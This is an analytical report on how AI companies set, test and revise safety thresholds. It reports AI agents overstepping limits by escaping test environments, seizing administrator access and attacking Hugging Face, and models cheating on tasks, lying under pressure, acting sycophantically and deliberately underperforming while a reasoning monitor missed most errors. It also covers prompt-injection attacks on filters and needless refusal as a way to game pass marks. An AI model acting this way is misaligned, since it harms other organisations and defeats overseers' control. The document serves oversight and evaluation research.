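OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. The company fixed several weaknesses, resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and lost control of the agents again the next day. A threshold that required OpenAI to halt testing after a dangerous incident might have prevented the attack. One of the models was already rated High under OpenAI's capability levels, but that rating did not require the company to stop testing.

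Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In a separate incident on 19 July, agents using another internal model from Astra's family found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to Artifactory and then took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI says this model had gone through different late-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. Even so, the company took nearly three weeks to say that Astra might be Critical.

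OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training, and it tests the new environment by having its strongest models try to break out. These changes should make another escape less likely, but they don't change the capability levels.

### How weak testing loosens a trigger

If the research model had reached Critical, better tests might have revealed it sooner. Weak elicitation makes a trigger laxer even when its wording stays the same. Suppose a company sets its trigger at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model has a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt. Testers who allow one attempt will record a score of about 10%. If they allow 20 independent attempts at each task, they will record about 88%. Criminals can usually try 20 times, so the second score is closer to what the model would do for them.

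Early testers often made this kind of mistake. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, retested models on hacking tasks that Meta had designed. It gave them tools such as a debugger and more room to reason, and the best score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Later that year Palisade Research scored 95% on beginner-level hacking problems on which Google DeepMind had reported 29%. Palisade used repeated attempts and ordinary tools, but it also had newer models, so better elicitation explains only part of the difference. Stein-Perlman adds that OpenAI promised in its original framework to test versions of its models that it had trained for a particular misuse, but ignored that commitment.

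Testing has improved in some respects since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several ways the company tried to draw out the model's ability, and it adjusts for refusals. On a test of practical know-how at each stage of making a biological weapon, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the 80% cut-off. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90%. Without this adjustment, the model would have looked less able because it had learned to refuse.

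| Biology test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical know-how and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

A fourth test covered errors in protocols that depend on unwritten laboratory knowledge. Astra exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High for biology. The cut-offs could be stricter, meaning lower. The first two are set at roughly the 80th percentile of experts, but OpenAI's trigger concerns help to novices, and a novice might learn a great deal from a model only as good as an average expert. The average expert scored 22% on the virology test.

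Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI's tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, which might be higher with better elicitation. He would add a safety buffer to the result. A buffer of ten percentage points would have put Astra over the cut-off on the protocol test as well. That would not have changed this rating, but a buffer could matter for a model that is close to the cut-off on every test.

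Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. To study the related problem of sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that it sandbags on its own, but it does mean that OpenAI could no longer count on noticing if a model like Astra tried to.

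Outside testers could provide a second opinion, but some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with a cap on use, which rules out long tests. A good test of hacking ability also needs software flaws that no model has seen. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI instead used 20 recently disclosed flaws for Astra, which is cheaper but is a less certain measure of whether a model can find new ones.

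### When the model cheats

Even a thorough test can give very different results depending on how testers score cheating. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher when successful cheats count as successes rather than failures.

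The low estimate is less than a day and a half of work, and the high one is almost seven 40-hour weeks. If a company had set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached it. METR did not consider the estimates robust, so neither of them is the model's true ability. A company that used this measure for a trigger would have to set both the number and the scoring rule before the test.

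How to score a cheat depends on the danger being tested. It counts as a failure if the company wants to know whether a model can do honest research, but as a success if the company wants to know whether the model can break into computers and the cheat involves doing so. The agents at Hugging Face were also cheating, and scoring only their intended tasks would have missed the most important thing the test revealed about their ability.

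### Where a level may be too strict

Errors in the other direction are also possible. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had access to mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. People who expected chatbots to turn novices into competent virologists could reasonably lower their estimates after this result.

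The trial suggests that written tests can overstate danger. A model may outscore experts on questions about laboratory mistakes and still fail to help a beginner with unsteady hands and a contaminated sample. OpenAI allows for this in Astra's system card, where it calls the High rating for biology precautionary and says further laboratory studies could change it. If those studies lead OpenAI to lower the rating, it will have refused some legitimate questions from biologists for little gain in safety.

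Yet the trial cannot rule out a dangerous level of help, even from the models it used. Only about four people out of 77 succeeded in one group and five out of 76 in the other. With so few successes, a standard calculation puts the effect of AI anywhere between cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths and almost tripling it. A trigger set at a doubling would fall inside that range. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group.

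It also cannot settle the matter for current models, which are more than a year newer. The written tests can't settle it either, because some are now too easy for the best models. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the biology tests on which Astra exceeded the cut-off, since they may no longer distinguish between strong models. On the test of practical know-how, Astra's adjusted score was similar to those of its predecessors, which could mean either that the danger has stopped growing or that the test no longer measures it. A larger trial with a 2026 model would help show which is true. Until someone runs one, a company has better grounds for keeping its biological safeguards than for claiming that its models have made them necessary.

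## Pass marks for a model's behaviour

Capability triggers are based on what a model can do when someone pushes it. Companies also need to know what it tends to do, such as whether it lies to users or goes beyond its instructions. A pass mark for behaviour is the worst score a company will accept on a test of these tendencies. xAI's honesty rule is a useful example because xAI tied release to a specific score on a named public test, and it also published scores for the models it released.

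### How MASK scores a lie

The test, MASK, has 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), testers first record the model's answer in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie. They then ask about the same matter in a separate scenario to find out what the model treats as true, and compare the two answers. For example, testers might tell a model to act as press officer for a toy company and have a journalist ask whether the company has recalled a product. If the model denies the recall to the journalist but confirms it when someone asks neutrally, it has lied.

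The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The honesty score is the share of all other questions, including those the model dodged and those on which it had no consistent belief. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 700 of the 1,000 questions and lies on 490 of those. Its dishonesty rate is 49%, but it lied on 70% of the questions where it had a consistent belief. A model could also improve its honesty score by becoming less consistent in its neutral answers.

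MASK can also make a model look worse than it is. Its scenarios are designed to elicit lies, so a rate of 49% does not mean that the model lies in half of its ordinary conversations. And a model that lies because its instructions call for it may just be obedient, which is a different problem from deceiving its developer to pursue its own goals. This supports the critics who say that MASK has little to do with catastrophe.

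### The rule and the models xAI released

On 20 August 2025 xAI adopted a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 as its criterion for releasing a model. The table gives the dishonesty and *sycophancy* rates for its models around that time. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the rest come from xAI's model cards.

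| Model | Dishonesty rate (must be below 50%) | Sycophancy rate (no pass mark) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 19% |

Grok Code Fast 1 clearly failed, and xAI released it anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the rule. Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release by claiming that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the card never mentions the threshold. xAI wrote there that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns".

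This argument has some merit. xAI ran MASK on the model in conversation, without the software that lets it edit files and run code, so the score is a poor guide to how it behaves in its main job. xAI also suggested that its safety training had raised the rate by teaching the model to answer any request that showed no clear criminal intent. But xAI acknowledges in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat. The rule also had no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. A coding agent that misreports its work could do more damage than a chatbot that misleads a journalist. If xAI thought MASK was the wrong test for such a model, it could have written an exception into the rule and chosen another test before it saw the score.

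Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly passed. Gallagher calls its 49% an "honesty rate", but xAI's card gives it as the dishonesty rate, which makes the honesty score 51%. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* also gives it as the dishonesty rate. About ten more dishonest answers would have made the model fail. If the 1,000 questions are a fair sample of similar situations, its true dishonesty rate could plausibly be between 46% and 52%, and a model with a true rate of 51% would pass about a quarter of the time. A pass mark therefore needs a safety margin, as a capability trigger does.

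The score is also less reassuring because xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its product's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. According to its framework, xAI uses system prompts to tell its models not to deceive users, so the model presumably lied on nearly half the questions despite such an instruction.

The rule was not a meaningful threshold, because the only model that failed it still went on sale. It is also doubtful that a dangerous model would have failed it. Grok 4 was already seven percentage points below the limit when xAI published the rule. Every general-purpose model in the table passed, but all of them would have failed a limit of 40%. An outsider can't tell whether xAI chose 50% to suit the models it had, but the framework contains no argument for that number over any other.

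Behaviour also got worse without breaking the rule. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Thinking, dishonesty rose by six points and sycophancy nearly tripled. xAI had planned to add thresholds for other tests, but in the meantime a model could not fail for sycophancy, however severe.

xAI's framework contained a second pass mark, for dangerous knowledge. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In tests for Grok 4.1, xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and almost none of the chemistry ones. When testers added a *prompt injection*, text designed to override a system's instructions, the filter missed 20% and 12%. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these figures do not prove that Grok 4.1 failed. They do show that the result could depend on whether the test includes attacks, which the rule left open.

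xAI kept both pass marks in its framework of December 2025. They no longer stand. The June 2026 version has no numerical threshold, and xAI now bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company does still measure honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using a modified version of MASK in April, while xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a test called MASK-Rectified and notes a correction to the MASK result five days after the card first appeared. Fixing a flawed test is sensible, but a limit of one half on the new version could be stricter or laxer than the same limit on the old one.

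### What a clean test shows

Half is a strange limit to set for lying, and a stricter company might allow no failures at all. But even a model with a perfect score could fail more often than the score suggests.

Suppose a model fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

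(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, a model that gets through 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The true rate may well be far lower, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million similar conversations |
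|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A company that wants to show a failure rate below one in a million therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. Automated testing might make that practical if each trial is a short question and another model can grade the answer. It is much harder if each trial takes a coding agent a day, or if an expert has to judge whether the model did anything wrong. A test can still be useful if the model fails once. With one failure in 1,000 trials, the highest plausible failure rate is just under 0.5%, compared with 0.3% if there are none.

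Rounding can undo much of this precision. Grok 4 Fast had an answer rate of 0.00 on requests that xAI wanted it to refuse. Because that figure is rounded to two decimal places, the true rate could be anything below 0.5%, or up to 5,000 answers per million such requests. xAI also found later that, by mistake, the refusal results in its earlier model cards covered only the English prompts in a set that also included Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. When it ran the full set on Grok 4.1 Thinking, the answer rate was 7%. The two models differ, so language may not explain the whole gap, but xAI could not have learned from English prompts alone how its models behaved in Arabic.

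The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles the first version safely will probably handle the rest. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 290 independent prompts. If the model passes them all, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%, instead of 0.3%.

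### When a benchmark can certify safety

Some critics conclude from these limits that safety *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, are close to worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a benchmark's usefulness depends on how rare the harm is, and that a company can calculate this before it runs the test.

Her method compares the hypothesis that a model has an unacceptable failure rate with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable one, which in her main examples is half as high. A clean result supports the second hypothesis only to the extent that acceptable models are more likely than unacceptable ones to produce it. The value of any pass depends on this same comparison between dangerous and safe models.

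Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, as the widely used AdvBench does. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000, an unacceptable model has a 59% chance of a clean result, meaning no failures, and an acceptable one has a 77% chance. For someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be either, a clean result lowers the chance that it is unacceptable only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers that chance to about 7%. The benchmark is therefore useful for detecting fairly common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

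In the second case, though, requiring a perfect score would reject many acceptable models. A model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 7% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a mistake, so a company with this requirement would hold back about 93% of such models. If it wants to allow that rate, it should use more prompts and allow a few failures.

Kaur's general result gives the lowest unacceptable rate that a clean benchmark can address:

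lowest rate ≈ −ln(*τ*) / (*N*(1 − *r*))

Here *N* is the largest number of independent trials the company can run, *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and *τ* is the factor by which a clean result must reduce the odds that the model is unacceptable. If the company can run 100,000 trials, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and a clean result need only halve the odds, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, a clean result on a benchmark of that size would not even halve the odds.

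The required reduction should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs a hundredfold reduction, which takes about 900 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of questions. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result is as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts answered safely on a benchmark looking for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Developers could measure how often their attackers succeed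 against models they know are unsafe. Kaur finds that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch them. She also warns against counting each message from an attacker as a separate trial, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has made only one attempt.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and she acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary and dates from 1983. Her harm rates are assumptions, since nobody knows how often a current model would give serious help with, say, a chemical weapon. The conclusion doesn't depend much on her comparison with a rate half as high. If the acceptable rate were close to zero, the company would need about half as many trials, but a benchmark with a few thousand questions would still be too small to test for a one-in-a-million failure. For harms that rare,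 she thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and state what other evidence they rely on.

Even a very large benchmark can be misleading if its questions differ from what people ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular benchmark with about 9,000 real questions from users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A company therefore can't convert a score on these benchmarks directly into a failure rate among its customers. The mismatch isn't a serious flaw in a test of resistance to attackers, since they don't write like ordinary users.

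### What most safety benchmarks leave out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found similar gaps when they reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for known risks with predetermined prompts, and just two look for unanticipated failures. For 79%, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative. They did not review companies' release decisions, so a developer with better private tests could avoid some of these problems.

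A pass mark based on such a benchmark treats every failure alike. Suppose that, in 1,000 trials each, one model gives 20 slightly rude answers and another gives one user instructions for a nerve agent. Their failure rates are 2% and 0.1%, so only the second model would pass if the limit were 1%.

The same score can also allow different amounts of harm in different categories, because some requests are more common than others. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with the share of real conversations that involved each kind of request. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, so it would pass a 95% limit in both categories. But users made requests involving hate or toxic language nearly three times as often. Per million conversations, the model would fail to refuse an estimated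 11 requests about self-harm and 69 involving hate or toxic language.

The number of users also matters. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the same researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times greater, largely because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates, and another AI model graded the answers. Still, a company with hundreds of millions of users has reason to set a stricter pass mark than one with a few thousand, even if their models behave identically.

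Another weakness is that 68% of the benchmarks use a single prompt and a single answer. Real conversations give a model more chances to fail, because a user can rephrase a request after a refusal. The user could also split one dangerous question into ten harmless-looking ones. A refusal rate would not reveal this, because the model would be right to answer each one.

High refusal rates can also come from needless caution. A model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect score for refusing dangerous ones, but it would be useless to a student. A pass mark for refusing dangerous requests therefore needs a second one for answering harmless requests, so that a company can't meet the first by making its model less useful.

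A model may also behave differently as an agent than in chat. Grok 4.1 Thinking answered 7% of harmful requests in chat but complied with 14% of malicious tasks as an agent. The figures for the Non-Thinking version were 5% and 4%, so acting as an agent does not always make a model less safe. A company has to test each version in each setting where it plans to sell that version.

### Better than the last model

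A company may point to improvement over its previous model instead of defending a fixed pass mark. OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes, in which a model acts against what people intended, fell by more than four-fifths on one internal test, from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. A few hundred runs of each model would be enough to rule out chance. If the test was the same for both models and they did not treat it differently, OpenAI made real progress on the behaviour it measured.

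That doesn't show that 3.4% is acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor standard because it was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July. A rate of 3.4% is about one run in 29, which might be tolerable if the outcome is an unwanted edit to a file but not if it is an attack on another company. The total number of misaligned outcomes would also rise, despite the lower rate, if customers gave Astra more than about five and a half times as many similar tasks as they gave its predecessor.

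A lower rate could also mean that the model has become better at hiding what it does. OpenAI's monitor was far worse at catching deliberate errors by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the alignment test's scoring relied on a similar monitor, some of the improvement might not be real. This would be much less of a worry if the testers checked what the model had done to files and systems.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for this test. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether Astra passed easily or narrowly, or whether the company would have released it at 10%. A comparison with the previous model could have served as a rule if OpenAI had committed to it in advance. Grok 4.1 passed xAI's fixed limit but would have failed such a rule, because it was more dishonest than Grok 4. Under the same rule, though, a very dishonest model would pass if its predecessor was slightly worse.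 A company can avoid both problems by requiring each model to stay within a fixed limit and be no worse than the last one, with some allowance for chance.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that the company takes behaviour seriously. OpenAI held the model back because, according to Reuters, it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The bad result changed what the company did, at some commercial cost, whereas xAI released a model that exceeded its own published limit by more than 20 points.

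Yet OpenAI does not appear to have published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, or the model's score. The model may have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the incidents of the summer. It is also possible that the two models behaved much alike and that OpenAI would not release GPT-6 Astra today. The answer matters to the customers now using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both models' scores on the same test and the score it required.

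## How companies have reinterpreted and rewritten their thresholds

A company whose next model is about to cross a threshold can change the model, its plans or the threshold. It can change the threshold by rewriting it or by interpreting the existing wording in a more convenient way. Either can be honest, because early thresholds were guesses and a company that never revised one would be ignoring what it had learned.

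### What separates revision from evasion

A company is justified in revising a threshold if it has learned something about the danger or how to measure it, and would have made the same change even if its next model were far below the threshold. It is evading the threshold if it makes the change because the old rule would have stopped something it wanted to do.

The fictional rule about hospital networks holds back any model that takes control of 10 or more of 40 replicas. Suppose a model takes control of 12, and the laboratory then finds that it had left the administrator's password in a text file on three of them. The laboratory would be justified in repairing those three and repeating the test, even though the retest follows a bad result and helps the company, but it would not be justified in raising the trigger to 15 because a rival is about to launch.

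Outsiders can't see a company's purpose, but they can usually answer four questions that bear on it:

- Did the change come before or after a model neared the level?
- Did the company publish its reasons and a log of what it changed?
- Did protection rise or fall?
- Did anyone independent agree with the change?

The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. Companies learn most about a level when a model approaches it, so honest revisions will cluster then too. Others will fall near a release by chance. If a company released a major model every three months and revised its framework at random times, about one revision in thirteen would come in the week before a release. Lowering protection doesn't necessarily show bad faith either, since the old level may have been too strict. To remove the doubt, a company could test its next model under both the old and new rules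 and publish both results.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's December 2023 trial framework had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The April 2025 version kept only high and critical, and changed what several thresholds covered.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | High models too, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgment replaces a score |
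| Critical for cyberattack, first route | Exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Exploits them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Known biological threats | Critical if the model "enables anyone" to create one | High if it helps people with a basic technical background | Laxer |
| Escape from the company's control | Critical if the model can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" | A subject for research, with no level | Laxer |
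| Persuasion | Four levels, the highest for a model that can sway "almost anyone" against their own interest | Not covered | Laxer |

The new release rule loosens the old one less than it seems to. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could already release a model with high-level abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. OpenAI checked this by rerunning the same capability tests with the safeguards on. It now calls that method "flawed", with some reason, since a model that refuses every test question will score low even if a simple jailbreak gets round the refusals. But the old rule stated a level that outsiders could compare with a test result. Under the new rule, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

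The cyberattack change counts in OpenAI's favour because it made the Critical level, which Astra later reached, easier to reach. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra fell far short of covering all software, so with the 2023 wording it could have rated Astra Critical only under the criterion for models that devise new attack strategies, which both versions include.

OpenAI's biological thresholds, by contrast, became looser. Under the 2023 framework, a model that let complete amateurs make a known pathogen would have been rated Critical, which could have stopped its development. Under the 2025 version, it would be rated High, and OpenAI could release it with safeguards. The 2023 framework also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop any new threat, while the 2025 version covers only "highly dangerous" new threats and rates those models Critical.

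Persuasion was the most visible loss. OpenAI said persuasion does not fit its criteria because it now tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would address persuasion through its ban on using its products for political manipulation, its investigations of misuse and its work with legislators. This is a reasonable argument about a harm that is hard to measure and rarely kills anyone directly. However, persuasion might meet the last criterion, since a manipulated election might be impossible to remedy. OpenAI also introduced the criteria in the same document that applied them, so outsiders could not object before they took effect.

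OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, rated that model medium for persuasion before safeguards, one level below the point at which the old rule would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk or hold the model back. Nothing public shows that a later model was about to score high, but OpenAI expected stronger models soon. It wrote that its most advanced systems could not yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of ones that could.

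*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that OpenAI revised the framework right before releasing its o3 model. Mowshowitz thanks the company for setting out its plans but has "several fundamental disagreements" with them. OpenAI says it consulted outsiders, though it names nobody who endorsed the result. The log of twelve key changes it published includes the removal of persuasion, but omits the new wording of the Critical level for cyberattacks and the removal of the clause about amateurs. Readers can find those two changes only by comparing the two versions.

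### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

When a company rewrites a rule, readers can compare the old and new versions. OpenAI left the text of its framework unchanged in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cyberattack ability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

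The dispute is about protection against the model's own misbehaviour, not misuse by customers. For a model rated High for cyberattacks, the framework requires such protection before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also show *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

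OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Next to the requirement, OpenAI describes a model slipping past its monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which suggests that it had autonomous models in mind. But the appendix on safeguards is strong evidence against this reading. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe enough, and suggests as evidence a test showing that the model cannot act on its own. A model without autonomy would therefore *meet* the requirement, and OpenAI would have to demonstrate that the model lacks autonomy.

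If a company cannot measure a model's autonomy, OpenAI's reading does not require it to add the safeguards, but the appendix's reading requires it to rely on something else, such as monitoring what the model does or restricting its access to other systems.

The critics' case is also incomplete. The clause covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers would not by itself have breached it. Critics would also have to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model widely without adequate safeguards. Even so, OpenAI announced its reading only when it had a finished model that the stricter reading would have burdened. It also doesn't appear to have amended the clause in the following months, although that would have been the natural response to finding a safety rule unclear.

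The disagreement looked more important after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The disputed clause might not have covered that test, but the appendix lists monitoring among the safeguards against a misbehaving model.

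### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any.

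According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also carried out "additional safety evaluations", which had shown the update to be safe. The following week Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think ran on an unannounced new model, and that people used it for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

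That inference may be right, but the complaint doesn't depend on it, because Google's commitment is about gains in performance, whatever model produces them. If extra reasoning alone had more than doubled a score, the update would still have been a strong candidate for new tests. However, the comparison may exaggerate the gain, because it compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro instead of the previous Deep Think. Skill at abstract puzzles is also only a reason to look for dangerous abilities, not a dangerous ability in itself, and Google says it did look for them.

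The remaining fault is that Google showed nobody the results. In the quoted commitment, Google promised to evaluate but not to publish, so it may have kept its word. But outsiders can't tell whether a company tested an update and found it safe or decided afterwards that old tests were enough. The facts are less certain here than in the other disputed cases.

### Anthropic gives up the commitment to pause

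Anthropic rewrote its policy far more openly in February 2026. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 opens instead with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", which sets out what the company thinks every developer should do. Anthropic deals with its own plans separately, in a roadmap and regular risk reports. An appendix covers what Anthropic will do in view of its competitors.

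In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defended the rewrite partly by arguing that the old promise had never been absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had committed to pause even if others didn't, and holds Anthropic responsible for that.

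A critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on rivals. He argued that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise if it had meant one, and he called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The critic's argument is stronger. A right to revise a promise does not make the promise conditional while it is in force, and version 2.2 stated the commitment in the first sentence of its summary, nine months before Anthropic removed it.

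The timing also raises suspicion, since Anthropic expected to face its most burdensome thresholds soon. But Anthropic concluded that it would not be able to comply and said so before it had declared any model over those thresholds, so it didn't rewrite the rule to release one finished model.

Williams and Freund, who are independent of Anthropic, give qualified support to the way it made the change, but stop short of agreeing that the world is safer for it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. However, they worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also point out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, although version 3.0 does provide for external review.

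In March 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its policy, which added a trigger for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for automated research into two levels. Six weeks later, version 2.2 widened the group of *insiders*, people with access from inside the company, whom Anthropic's security standard did not have to stop. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic recorded the change in its log, but made it in the same month that it first put that standard into force. This fits the pattern of a company easing a requirement just as it has to meet it more closely than version 3.0 does. Anthropic may also have realised, when it tried to build the protection, that the old wording asked for something no developer could yet provide. In that case, it could have kept the old standard as a goal and published how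 far short it fell.

Anthropic now keeps that kind of record for its plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves completed and changed goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic declared it complete in October, almost three months early. This was the company's own judgement, but readers can see exactly what it had promised.

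### Separate documents for the law

Critics objected to Anthropic's rewrite partly because no law prevented it. California requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, but a company can keep its ambitions from becoming legal obligations by publishing them in a separate document from the one it writes to comply with the law.

Anthropic did so just before the act took effect. Gallagher writes that its Frontier Compliance Framework is much thinner than its main policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. The commitment to pause was in the main policy, so Anthropic could drop it two months later without amending the compliance framework.

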